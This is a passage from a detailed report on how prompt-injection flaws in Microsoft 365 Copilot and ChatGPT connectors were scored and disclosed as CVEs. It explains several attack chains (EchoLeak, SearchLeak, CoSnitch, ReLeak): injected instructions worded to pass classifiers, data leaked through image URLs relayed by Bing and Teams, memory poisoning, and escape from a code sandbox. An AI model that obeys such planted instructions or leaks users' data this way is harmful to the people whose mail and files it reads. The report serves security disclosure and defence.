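| Impact | 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 0.004 = 4.72 | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Total | 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.30 | 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49 |
| Published score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The formula applies both the small 0.004 correction in Microsoft's column and the factor of 1.08 when the scope changes. Microsoft's score would have been 8.6 with the scope change but no integrity loss, and 8.2 with the integrity loss but no scope change, so the scope decision accounts for more of the gap.

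In CVSS, the scope changes when a flaw in one component harms something under the control of a different security authority. (Aim's "scope violation" is an unrelated term.) Microsoft's choice implies that the damage reached beyond Copilot, but Microsoft did not identify what was harmed. It was most likely the mail and file services that held the stolen text, or the user's browser. NVD's choice treats Copilot and the data it reads as one system. NVD could argue that Copilot already had permission to read the text and that the mail and file services worked correctly. Microsoft's reading is more convincing, because the text belonged to services with their own access controls, and the sender of the email had no rights in any of them.

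Microsoft's rating of low integrity loss means that an attacker could alter some data, with limited consequences, but Microsoft did not say which data. The attacker controlled part of Copilot's answer, adding an image and suppressing the reference to the email, so a user would have received an altered answer. NVD evidently did not count this. Aim's claim of a "complete compromise" of data integrity goes far beyond both ratings. Taken literally, it would have raised Microsoft's score to the maximum of 10.

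Microsoft and NVD also both scored EchoLeak as needing no user interaction, which CVSS defines as participation by anyone other than the attacker. The victim does have to ask Copilot a question, but both treated that as ordinary use of the product, which matches the narrower meaning of "zero-click". They could have counted the question as interaction, which would have reduced Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5, a drop of one severity level for each.

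The low complexity rating is also a judgement, because it implies that an attacker can expect repeated success. Microsoft had Aim's report and could have tested this, but like Aim, it published no success rate.

Microsoft added three codes for circumstances that can change over time. *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), by the security research company STAR Labs, explains the same codes for a later Copilot flaw. They mean that exploit code is unproven, that the vendor has issued an official fix, and that the vendor has confirmed the flaw. The codes lower a score of 9.3 to 8.1. "Unproven" is a strange description of EchoLeak, because Aim had built a working attack, although no code was public when Microsoft published the record.

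### The gaps, and which ones Aim filled

Ravia's article explains how the attack worked, which was the largest gap in what Microsoft published. It also specifies what could leak, which Microsoft's record describes only as "information". Microsoft did not dispute these details in its statement.

Neither company has stated how long customers were exposed. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* puts it at months. That is a safe minimum, since the attack worked in January and Microsoft was still finding problems in May. The weaknesses may be older, but Microsoft's texts don't show when the link filter first had its gap or when the Teams address first accepted requests of this kind. A company reviewing what its staff had discussed with Copilot would need a start date as well as an end date.

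Microsoft also did not describe the repair, and neither does Ravia. "Fully mitigated" could mean that engineers corrected the link filter and closed the Teams address, which would leave Copilot as easy to mislead as before. It could also mean that Microsoft changed how outside email reaches the model, which would protect against many more attacks. There is no public description of the problems found in May, and no public statement of whether CVE-2025-32711 covers them. Ravia mentions vulnerabilities beyond those in the main chain, but there is no public list of what Microsoft fixed.

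Microsoft did not tell administrators what to look for if they wanted to check their own systems. According to Ravia's article, Aim's email repeated the same instructions under a series of headings about office topics, so a security team could search old mailboxes for messages built that way. The search would catch only attackers who had copied Aim's format, which nobody outside Aim and Microsoft is known to have had before June. If the request that carried the data out came from a Teams server, the company's own network logs would not help either.

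### Were any customers affected?

Microsoft told Fortune that its customers were unaffected. It gave Cybersecurity Dive nearly the same statement, saying it had fixed the flaw "before our customers were impacted". Aim writes on its page that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected", but this repeats Microsoft's claim and is not independent support for it. Speaking for itself, Aim says only that it is not aware of any affected customers.

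Others describe the finding more cautiously. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted customers. SiliconANGLE reports that Microsoft found no evidence of exploitation, while SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports the company saying that attackers had not exploited the flaw. A lack of evidence supports the broader claim that no customers were affected only if the search was thorough enough to find any theft.

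"Affected" can also mean either that an organisation was vulnerable or that someone stole its data. Directly after reporting Microsoft's assurance, Aim tells readers that their organisation was very likely at risk until recently. Both statements can be true if "affected" has the second meaning. An administrator who read only Microsoft's assurance could easily have concluded that their organisation's Copilot had never been vulnerable.

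The claim is plausible. Specialists needed about three months to build the attack, and no account of criminals using it has surfaced. Microsoft was also well placed to check, since it could have searched stored email for hidden instructions and Teams' outgoing requests for web addresses containing private text. But an attacker might have used different wording or another permitted site, and Microsoft might already have deleted the oldest logs. It could also have been difficult to tell a theft from the ordinary requests that Teams makes to outside pages.

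Microsoft has not said which of these checks it made or how far back it looked. It had already fixed the flaw, so disclosing the period it searched would not have helped an attacker.

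## Why did a flaw with nothing to install get a CVE?

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE identifier under a policy it had announced in June 2024, a year before the flaw became public. Until then, cloud companies generally kept a flaw out of the CVE catalogue if customers didn't need to take any action.

### Why the catalogue left out hosted services

Administrators use CVE records mainly to decide which updates to install, and a hosted service has no updates for them to install. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency*, the post that announced the policy, describes how cloud providers used to keep quiet about flaws they had already fixed, because the industry believed that customers with no update to install needed no further information to stay secure.

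The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, complained that the catalogue's criteria excluded flaws in some increasingly common kinds of IT service. Others thought the old practice was sensible. Alexander, a vulnerability management specialist and blogger, imagines a flaw in a hosted customer database that the vendor instantly fixes for everyone, and asks what good an identifier would do. He also expected Microsoft's change to make the catalogue grow much faster.

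As the number of CVE records grows, so does the work for the people who have to sort through them. A researcher at Cisco counted 48,171 new records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). However, hosted services may account for few of them. Google Cloud, which has a policy like Microsoft's, has published only 21 records since 2025, according to *What is the GoogleCloud CNA?*. Some of those may concern software that customers install.

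### Microsoft's June 2024 policy

Lisa Olson, who manages Microsoft's security releases, wrote that the company would issue CVEs for "critical cloud service vulnerabilities" whether or not customers had to install a patch or do anything else. She did not define "critical" or promise anything about less severe flaws. If she meant the CVSS band of that name, which starts at 9.0, EchoLeak qualified under Microsoft's score of 9.3 but would not have under the National Vulnerability Database's 7.5. Microsoft may have meant its own severity ratings instead, but in both cases it rates the flaw and so decides whether its promise applies.

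Olson's main reason was that so much computing had moved to the cloud that providers had to be open about the significant flaws they found and fixed there. She argued that sharing this information helps Microsoft and its partners learn. She also linked the policy to the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's company-wide security programme, which includes a commitment to transparency. Olson accepted that some customers would not want to spend time on records that required no action, so Microsoft added a column to its Security Update Guide showing whether customers had to act, and a matching field for programs that read the guide.

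She also pointed to a change in the CVE Program's rules for CNAs, the organisations that assign identifiers. The programme's board approved version 4.0 on 8 May 2024, but it took effect only on 8 August, after Microsoft had adopted its policy. One of the new rules recommends an identifier for a seriously harmful flaw even when customers have nothing to do, and she drew attention to the word "or" in it.

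### What the rules require

Under the CVE Program's rule 4.2.2.2, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) "SHOULD Publicly Disclose and assign a CVE ID" if a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if it requires action or risk assessment by anyone other than the CNA or the supplier. The program uses SHOULD for recommendations and MUST for duties.

A flaw in a hosted assistant can meet either condition. A company may need to assess what an outsider could have read even if it has nothing to install. But the rule only recommends publication. Alexander overstated the new rules by writing that they "require" CNAs to add such flaws, while Olson more accurately wrote that they encourage it. The text she quoted in 2024 is unchanged in version 4.2.0, which took effect on 25 August 2026. The programme's revision history lists no change to this rule in that version or in version 4.1.0, which was in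 force when EchoLeak appeared.

Under a stricter rule, CNAs "MUST NOT consider the type of technology" as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier. The programme's examples include cloud and artificial intelligence, so a vendor cannot refuse just because its product is a cloud service or uses a language model. It can still refuse because it considers the harm minor and nobody outside the company needs to act. Vendors will nearly always have such a reason, so this rule alone probably forces few publications.

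Most of the other firm duties apply only if the vendor chooses to assign an identifier. The vendor MUST then give the identifier to whoever reported the flaw. Somebody MUST disclose the flaw publicly, or the vendor MUST withdraw the identifier. Once the vendor has disclosed the identifier, it SHOULD publish the record within 24 hours and MUST do so within 72.

The programme expects CNAs to judge for themselves whether a vulnerability exists, how much harm it could do, and whether others need to assess the risk. A CNA that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort SHOULD lean towards assigning an identifier. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" defence SHOULD NOT normally count as a vulnerability, so Aim's bypass of Copilot's injection classifier would probably not have received an identifier without the data theft that followed.

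CNAs also judge how many identifiers a case needs. They SHOULD give separate identifiers to flaws that can be fixed independently, but SHOULD assign a single identifier to conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination. Ravia counted three vulnerabilities in EchoLeak's main chain, and Microsoft published one identifier. Microsoft could argue that the theft needed the whole chain, but engineers could presumably have fixed the link filter and the Teams address independently.

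### What the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag means

A CNA MUST put this tag on a record when every known product listed in it exists only as a fully hosted service. If the flaw also affects software that customers run themselves, the CNA MUST NOT use the tag.

Olson described the tag differently, as a sign that customers need to take no action, and SecurityWeek reports that Google Cloud uses it the same way. The two meanings usually coincide, but a flaw in a hosted service can leave customers with work to do, such as replacing passwords that may have leaked. The record for such a flaw would still carry the tag under the CVE Program's definition, so a security team that used the tag to filter out records needing no action would miss it. Conversely, a product sold in both hosted and installable forms gets no tag, although its hosted customers may have nothing to do. The column in Microsoft's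 guide shows directly whether customers need to act, so it is the better filter for Microsoft's products.

### What a finder can do when the vendor declines

Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* (2024) lists the vendor's right of first refusal among the three biggest changes in version 4.0. If the vendor refuses, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public.

If a vendor rejects a report because it says the flaw is not a vulnerability, and the flaw is still private, the finder must go through the CVE programme's dispute procedure. If the vendor accepts that the flaw exists but chooses not to assign an identifier, a finder that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope may assign one or ask a "CNA of last resort" to assign one and publish the record. The rule is less clear about whether an independent researcher who is not a CNA can also ask a CNA of last resort.

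A finder has much more power after publishing a flaw. If the vendor has said in advance that it will not assign an identifier, or refuses or fails to answer within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides that one does, it must direct a CNA of last resort, or another suitable CNA, to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. So if Microsoft had declined to list EchoLeak, Aim could have published its article and then asked for a ruling.

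The 2026 version also limits confidentiality terms. A CNA MUST offer a way to request an identifier without conditions that restrict assigning it or publishing the record. A CNA that offers no such way loses its right of first refusal. This matters for reward programmes, where a finder may have promised silence in exchange for payment.

MITRE, the non-profit that runs the catalogue, acts as a CNA of last resort for flaws that no listed CNA covers, according to the CVE Program's *MITRE Corporation* entry. This route can work. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a case in which another CNA took up a researcher's dispute with a vendor and eventually published the record. That case involved open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. The route is harder to use for a hosted assistant, because outsiders can no longer reproduce the flaw once the vendor has repaired it.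 Daniel Larson of CISA told a forum organised by the CVE Program (2026) that CNAs of last resort depend on suppliers for product expertise and that their queues are growing.

Even a famous public flaw can go without an identifier for a while. According to CVE Program minutes, the chair of the programme's researcher group told the board in November 2025 that CNAs frequently point to each other as responsible in such cases. The group was testing a shared online channel, nicknamed "Dibs", where CNAs could claim a case.

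### Which assistant vendors are CNAs

Microsoft is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), and Olson called it one in June 2024. Its scope includes Copilot, since it assigned EchoLeak's identifier itself. Its stated policy on hosted products is still to publish critical flaws.

In April 2022 the CVE Program (2022) announced that Google had become the Root for all of Alphabet's CNAs, which by then included Android, Chrome and Google LLC. If Google refuses to assign an identifier to a public flaw in one of its own products, the operational rules require "an appropriate Root" to review the refusal, but they do not specify whether Google may be that Root.

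Google Cloud now has a CNA of its own. SecurityWeek reports that Google Cloud promised to assign identifiers to critical flaws in its products even when users do not have to act, and to publish advisories on its Security Bulletins page. It seems to have gone further at least once. vuln.today, a site that collects CVE records, lists a flaw in Google Integration Connectors with a score of 8.5, which is high but not critical. Google fixed that flaw on its servers on 11 December 2025, and customers did not have to act. Google made the promise for its cloud division, so it covers an assistant that reads Gmail and Calendar only if Google treats that assistant as a Cloud product.

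OpenAI is a CNA for its own products and services, and it set out its policy on assigning identifiers on 20 November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It generally assigns them to flaws in software it distributes, and only if the flaws are exploitable and important. For flaws on its own servers, it "will generally not reserve a CVE ID". It also excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model into breaking its rules. An indirect prompt injection that steals email is different and seems to fall within the policy because it compromises confidentiality, but OpenAI would still generally not give it an identifier if the fix is on OpenAI's servers.

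This seems to conflict with the rule against basing a decision solely on the type of technology. OpenAI could reply that "generally" allows exceptions and that its real test is whether users have to act, but the CVE Program lists harm as a sufficient reason to publish, with or without user action. A Root could also read OpenAI's policy as an advance refusal, which would let the finder of a public flaw ask for a ruling without waiting 72 hours. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* already includes a flaw in a hosted OpenAI product, CVE-2025-7021, which let a fake full-screen window in the Operator agent capture what the user typed.

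Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Its scope covers software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes, and "services" should include the hosted Claude assistant. The date is consistent with an April article in Infosecurity Magazine, in which a European official still called Anthropic a potential CNA.

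Anthropic is not known to have said when it will assign CVE identifiers to flaws in hosted Claude. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, and refers reports from outside researchers to a separate policy. Becoming a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products also doesn't let Anthropic assign identifiers to flaws in its competitors' products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a proposed pilot for AI companies that find flaws at scale, but even its participants may not assign an identifier to a flaw in a product whose supplier is itself a CNA.

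Salesforce also sells hosted AI assistants, but its CNA status and its policy on hosted flaws are unconfirmed.

### Who had to publish?

The CVE Program did not require any of these vendors to publish a record for a private flaw in a hosted assistant. Microsoft had promised to publish records, but only for flaws it considered critical, and Google Cloud had made the same promise for its own products. Google was otherwise free to choose, as was OpenAI once it became a CNA. OpenAI follows its published policy when it leaves out a server-side flaw, but an outside finder can challenge that decision once the flaw is public.

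Anthropic could not assign a CVE identifier to a flaw in Claude before 28 July 2026, and OpenAI could not assign one to a flaw in its products until it became a CNA. A missing identifier from those periods is therefore weaker evidence that the vendor chose to stay silent than it would be if the vendor could have assigned one. But not being a CNA doesn't explain a missing advisory, because any company can publish one on its own website. The vendor could also have asked MITRE for an identifier.

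## Has Microsoft treated other Copilot flaws the same way?

Since EchoLeak, Microsoft has published more than twenty CVE records for its Copilot products, many of them for flaws it had already fixed on its own servers. It also seems to have fixed at least two Copilot flaws without publishing a CVE record.

### Flaws that seem to have had no CVE

Johann Rehberger reported his Copilot attack in early 2024, a few months before Microsoft announced its policy on hosted services. The attack used an email that made Copilot search for other messages and hide what it found in a link. The flaw seems never to have had a CVE. *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), stack.watch's list of security records, has no entries for the product in 2023 or 2024. However, the list includes a 2021 flaw in the Office app, from before Copilot existed, and the site warns that some flaws may appear under other product names.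 Few cloud companies published such records in early 2024, so this case is weak evidence of what Microsoft does now.

The flaw that Zack Korman reported in August 2025 is a better test, because by then the policy was more than a year old. Korman found that Copilot could leave its actions out of a company's audit log, the record of who opened which file and when. This flaw seems to have had no CVE either, though the evidence is weaker. stack.watch lists EchoLeak as the only Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw of 2025, but its separate *Microsoft 365 Copilot Business Chat* page counts four records that year for the chat feature, and one of those could concern the audit log.

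If there was no CVE record, Microsoft probably did not consider the flaw critical, and its policy allowed it not to publish one. But the CVE Program also recommends a record when customers need to assess a risk, as they did here. Repairing Copilot would not restore the missing log entries, so a company that had used its log to rule out a leak needed to know that the log was incomplete and for which months.

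It is unconfirmed whether a third flaw, Reprompt, had a CVE. The data security company Varonis published the flaw in January 2026. Reprompt affected the consumer version of Copilot but not companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim had to click a link to Copilot's own website. The link's "q" parameter, the part of a web address that carries a search query, contained the attacker's instructions, and Copilot carried them out. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the safeguards against leaks applied only to the first request, so the instructions told Copilot to do everything twice. The attacker's server could then keep sending new instructions, even after the victim closed the chat. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

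### SearchLeak

In June 2026 Varonis reported that the same trick had worked on the paid product. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot treated the text in the link's "q" parameter as instructions. In the demonstration, the instructions told Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. A subject line can be enough to take over an account, because some services put login codes there.

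Microsoft had two defences that should have stopped the image from loading. Copilot wrapped its answer in a code block so that the browser would display an image tag as plain text, but it added the wrapper only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already sent the image request. The page's Content Security Policy also limited where images could come from, but it allowed any address under bing.com. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches whatever picture address it receives, so Bing's server passed the stolen title to the attacker, much as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

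Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak needed a click, but it was worse in another respect because the attacker chose what Copilot searched for. An EchoLeak attacker could take only what the model had in its context when the employee asked a question.

Microsoft published the record, CVE-2026-42824, on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis's article. Microsoft labelled the flaw "Critical" and gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which counts as medium.

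The label and the score can disagree because Microsoft arrives at them separately. It chooses the label from its own severity scale, which uses words. The score comes from the CVSS formula, in which a required click lowers the value for user interaction from 0.85 to 0.62, however valuable the mailbox behind it:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

A high loss of confidentiality, with no other loss and no change of scope, adds 3.595. The total is 6.430, which the formula rounds up to 6.5.

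The click explains only part of the gap between SearchLeak's 6.5 and EchoLeak's 9.3. Microsoft judged that EchoLeak involved a change of scope and a small loss of integrity, but that SearchLeak involved neither, although both attacks took text from the mail service and put an unwanted image into Copilot's answer. If Microsoft had judged those two points the same way for SearchLeak as for EchoLeak, SearchLeak would have scored 8.2 even with the click. On both points, Microsoft scored SearchLeak the way the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had scored EchoLeak, and Microsoft has not explained the change.

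STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists a second score of 7.5 for SearchLeak. It does not name the scorer, which may be NVD, though this is unconfirmed. The formula gives 7.5 if the attack is rated as needing no user interaction, an odd rating for a flaw that depends on a click. The page also describes the flaw as "missing authentication", the wording Microsoft used for a different Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-54130, so it may have mixed up the two records.

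TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported that Microsoft had rated SearchLeak "10/10 critical". Varonis had written that the flaw received a "max severity rating of critical", and TechRadar probably mistook this label for a score of 10 out of 10.

### CoSnitch

Varonis also found CoSnitch, a chain of flaws in the consumer Copilot, by talking to the assistant. Whenever Copilot refused a request, it explained why, and each explanation helped the researchers work out how its safeguards operated. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, they ended up with a link that ran a malicious prompt as soon as the victim clicked it.

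The link alone exposed only what the victim had told Copilot. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, the prompt could also collect passwords from emails and the contents of files. The chain also included an indirect prompt injection, in which a web page that the victim asked Copilot to summarise could write instructions into the assistant's permanent memory. Varonis says these instructions would survive a password change.

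Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025. Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2026-24301 on 21 January 2026, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026), and published the record on 18 August, after fixing the flaw. At least 230 days passed between Varonis's report and the published record, compared with roughly 130 to 160 for EchoLeak. Microsoft credits Lior Adar of Varonis, one other outside finder and one of its own employees, so several people may have found the same weakness.

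Microsoft labelled CoSnitch "Critical" and scored it 8.8. The title describes an information disclosure flaw, but the score also reflects a high loss of integrity and availability. The poisoned memory would explain the integrity rating. The record contains no explanation for the availability rating, which implies that an attacker could make the service or its data unavailable. With a loss of confidentiality alone, CoSnitch would have scored 6.5, the same as SearchLeak.

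### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs, the team that discovered EchoLeak, became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team published three new zero-click attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026).

All three attacks began as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieved when the employee asked an ordinary work question. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot refused direct commands but followed instructions phrased like legitimate requests. That wording got past Microsoft's classifiers for injected instructions, as Aim's email had in 2025. The attacks differed in how they got the data out.

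In the image chain, Copilot put confidential text into the address of an image in its answer. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing's servers passed the text to the attacker. Antipov notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026) that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed a click.

In the saved-file chain, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the stolen text in its address. It saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services, where background software processed it and followed the link. In Cato's tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. An employee watching Copilot's answer would have seen no image load because the data had not been sent yet.

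The code chain used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs for tasks such as calculations. Microsoft runs these programs in a sandbox, a sealed environment, and guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves it. Cato's researchers nevertheless sent data directly from the sandbox to an outside server. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

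Antipov says AI agents, directed by Cato's researchers, wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) matches each fix to its identifier. Faisal writes for a little-known site, but the article's dates agree with Antipov's.

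| Chain | Identifier | Fixed | Record public on 3 December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | Yes, since 17 September |
| Saved file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | Apparently not |
| Image through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | Apparently not |

Microsoft fixed the code interpreter flaw within 50 days of Cato's report and the other two within about three and a half months, faster than its work on CoSnitch.

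Faisal reports that two of the three identifiers were still marked "reserved" when Cato's article came out, so their records were not yet public. The stack.watch list supports this, since it runs to 23 November, after both fixes, and contains neither number. Antipov could not confirm public scores for these two flaws. For a time, customers had only Cato's account of two flaws that Microsoft had already repaired. With EchoLeak, Microsoft published its record on the same day as Aim's article, and with SearchLeak it published first. Microsoft may not have broken the CVE Program's 72-hour rule, because that deadline starts when the vendor discloses the identifier, and here Cato disclosed the identifiers.

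Microsoft first scored the code-interpreter flaw at 7.4 and later raised it to 8.6, according to Antipov. For a flaw that changes the scope and leaks confidential data, the scoring formula gives 7.4 if the victim has to take part and 8.6 if not. Microsoft may have first counted the employee's question to Copilot as user interaction and then changed its mind. Other combinations of values also produce 7.4, so this is only a likely explanation.

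Cato said it knew of no affected customers and no real attacks. Faisal's introduction attributes a stronger claim to Microsoft, that no customers were affected, but the article itself gives only Cato's statement. As with EchoLeak, it is unclear what Microsoft checked, if anything.

### The records since EchoLeak

The table below lists Copilot records that Microsoft published from June 2025 to November 2026. The details for SearchLeak, CoSnitch and the two flaws of 7 May come from Microsoft's records. The rest come mostly from stack.watch's copies of Microsoft's notices. A dash means the score is unconfirmed. The table leaves out the four Business Chat records from 2025 and may be missing others.

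"Elevation of privilege" means attackers gain rights they should not have, and "remote code execution" means they can run their own programs on someone else's system.

| Published | Identifier | Type of flaw and product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | Information disclosure, M365 Copilot | 9.3 |
| 22 January 2026 | CVE-2026-24307 | Information disclosure, M365 Copilot | 9.3 |
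| 12 March | CVE-2026-26133 | Information disclosure, M365 Copilot apps | – |
| 19 March | CVE-2026-24299 | Information disclosure, M365 Copilot | 5.3 |
| 19 March | CVE-2026-26136 | Information disclosure, Microsoft Copilot | – |
| 19 March | CVE-2026-26137 | Elevation of privilege, Business Chat | – |
| 23 April | CVE-2026-33102 | Elevation of privilege, M365 Copilot | 9.3 |
| 7 May | CVE-2026-26129 | Information disclosure, Business Chat | 7.5 |
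| 7 May | CVE-2026-26164 | Information disclosure, Business Chat | 7.5 |
| 22 May | CVE-2026-42827 | Information disclosure, M365 Copilot | 6.5 |
| 4 June | CVE-2026-42824 (SearchLeak) | Information disclosure, M365 Copilot | 6.5 |
| 4 June | CVE-2026-45497 | Remote code execution, M365 Copilot | 7.7 |
| 18 June | CVE-2026-54130 | Information disclosure, M365 Copilot | 9.8 |
| 18 June | CVE-2026-47645 | Elevation of privilege, Business Chat | 8.8 |
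| 19 June | CVE-2026-42895 | Tampering, Microsoft Copilot | 6.5 |
| 2 July | CVE-2026-41106 | Elevation of privilege, M365 Copilot | 9.3 |
| 14 July | CVE-2026-58617 | Elevation of privilege, M365 Copilot for iOS | – |
| 23 July | CVE-2026-50517 | Remote code execution, M365 Copilot | 9.9 |
| July | CVE-2026-48561 | Remote code execution, Microsoft Copilot | 9.6 |
| 18 August | CVE-2026-24301 (CoSnitch) | Information disclosure, Microsoft Copilot | 8.8 |
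| 17 September | CVE-2026-78501 (ReLeak) | Information disclosure, Business Chat | 8.6 |
| 17 September | CVE-2026-85885 | Elevation of privilege, M365 Copilot | 9.9 |
| 17 September | CVE-2026-85887 | Information disclosure, M365 Copilot | 7.7 |
| 23 November | CVE-2026-50691 | Elevation of privilege, M365 Copilot | 9.9 |

EchoLeak's record was therefore an early example of a regular practice. The increase does not prove that Copilot became less secure, since Microsoft also added features during this period and more people were looking for flaws. Not all of these flaws are prompt injections, either. For instance, Microsoft attributes CVE-2026-85887 to a wrongly assigned permission, which need not have involved a language model.

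The scores also suggest that when Microsoft promised in 2024 to publish "critical" cloud flaws, it meant those it chose to label "Critical", not those with CVSS scores of 9.0 or above. A 9.0 threshold would not have required Microsoft to publish SearchLeak. The company labelled SearchLeak, CoSnitch and both flaws of 7 May "Critical", although none of them reached 9.0. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) shows the same label beside a score of 5.3.

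Microsoft publishes some of these records without apparent outside pressure. Its *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* credits only Estevam Arantes, a Microsoft employee, and an Arantes is also credited for EchoLeak. No outside finder is known to have been preparing an article about this flaw, and customers would probably never have heard of it if Microsoft had fixed it quietly. This is the strongest evidence that the company follows its policy even when it could easily stay silent.

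### Are the newer records more detailed?

SearchLeak's record, like EchoLeak's, describes the flaw in one sentence. The newer SearchLeak sentence is longer because Microsoft spelled out the formal name of the weakness class, but it gives less information because, unlike EchoLeak's, it doesn't mention AI.

Microsoft used that sentence, word for word, for CVE-2026-24299 in March and CVE-2026-42827 in May. When it published CVE-2026-26164 on 7 May, it described an injection into output that another component uses, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) still shows that description. By 10 August Microsoft had replaced it with a fourth copy of the command-injection sentence, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), but had kept the weakness class. The description and the class now disagree, as they do in EchoLeak's record.

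Four flaws therefore have identical descriptions. Their numbers, dates, credits and scores differ, but only SearchLeak has a well-known public account of how it worked. For the other three, a security team cannot tell from the description whether the attack began with an email, a link or a document.

The most informative records concern software that customers install. Microsoft described CVE-2026-26133, from March, in almost the same words as EchoLeak, but GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) also lists the affected versions of the Android app, so users can check their phones. Action1's *CVE-2026-48561* explains how a flaw from July could let a malicious website make the Edge browser on Android send prompts to Copilot without asking the user. Action1 sells update-management software and wrote the explanation for customers who had an update to install.

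Microsoft reused the question and answer from EchoLeak's advisory in its notices for SearchLeak, CoSnitch and both flaws of 7 May. None of these notices gives the date the flaw appeared, the date of the repair or a description of what Microsoft changed.

### What the repeated attacks reveal about the fixes

SearchLeak and Cato's image chain both used Bing to relay stolen text to outside servers. Microsoft declared SearchLeak fully mitigated on 4 June 2026, but the relay still worked when Cato reported its chain, no earlier than 29 July.

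Microsoft's statement about SearchLeak could still have been true. Varonis says its attack needed every step to work, so Microsoft could stop it by fixing any one of them. Microsoft could have stopped Copilot from obeying the "q" parameter, or wrapped the answer in a code block from the start, and left Bing as it was. Cato would then have needed only another way to get an image into Copilot's answer. Or Microsoft may have closed the address Varonis had used, and Cato found a different one. The records do not mention Bing, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

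Fixing one link in an attack chain stops the reported attack but leaves the other links for the next attacker. In 2025, Reddy and Gujral recommended that Copilot's Content Security Policy allow individual sites instead of whole domains, but the policy Varonis encountered in 2026 still allowed everything under bing.com. A tighter list might have stopped both SearchLeak and Cato's image chain, though it would probably have limited Copilot's ability to show images from the web.

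Repairs also did not carry over reliably between products. Varonis had used the "q" parameter against the consumer Copilot in Reprompt, and wrote that it was surprised to find that this also worked in the business version, which was supposed to have stronger safeguards. Varonis has not said when it reported SearchLeak, so it is unclear how long Microsoft had to apply what it learned from Reprompt.

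EchoLeak leaked data through the answer on the employee's screen. The saved-file and code chains depended on Copilot's ability to save documents and run programs, so Microsoft had to guard those routes too. The sandbox failure is in some ways the least worrying, because engineers know how to build and test sandboxes. Microsoft had promised that no traffic could leave the sandbox, so once someone showed otherwise, the company had a specific fault to repair.

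The first step of the attack changed least. An email worded like a normal request got past Microsoft's classifiers in 2025 and again in 2026. Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection against such attacks, but the evidence supports its verdict on this point. It is less clear whether Copilot as a whole has become harder to attack, because published research mostly covers attacks that worked. Microsoft could answer that better than any outsider by publishing how often its own testers still break into Copilot.

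## How did OpenAI handle comparable flaws in ChatGPT's connectors?

In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI fixed at least four flaws that let attackers reach data through ChatGPT's connectors. Each time, the security company that found the flaw was the first to describe it publicly. There is no known CVE record or OpenAI advisory for any of them. The flaw most similar to EchoLeak is ShadowLeak, which Radware made public on 18 September 2025, about three months after EchoLeak.

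### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that spends five to 30 minutes browsing the web and then writes a report. Users can also connect it to Gmail so it can research their mail. Deep Research opens web pages itself, unlike Copilot in EchoLeak, which only wrote an answer.

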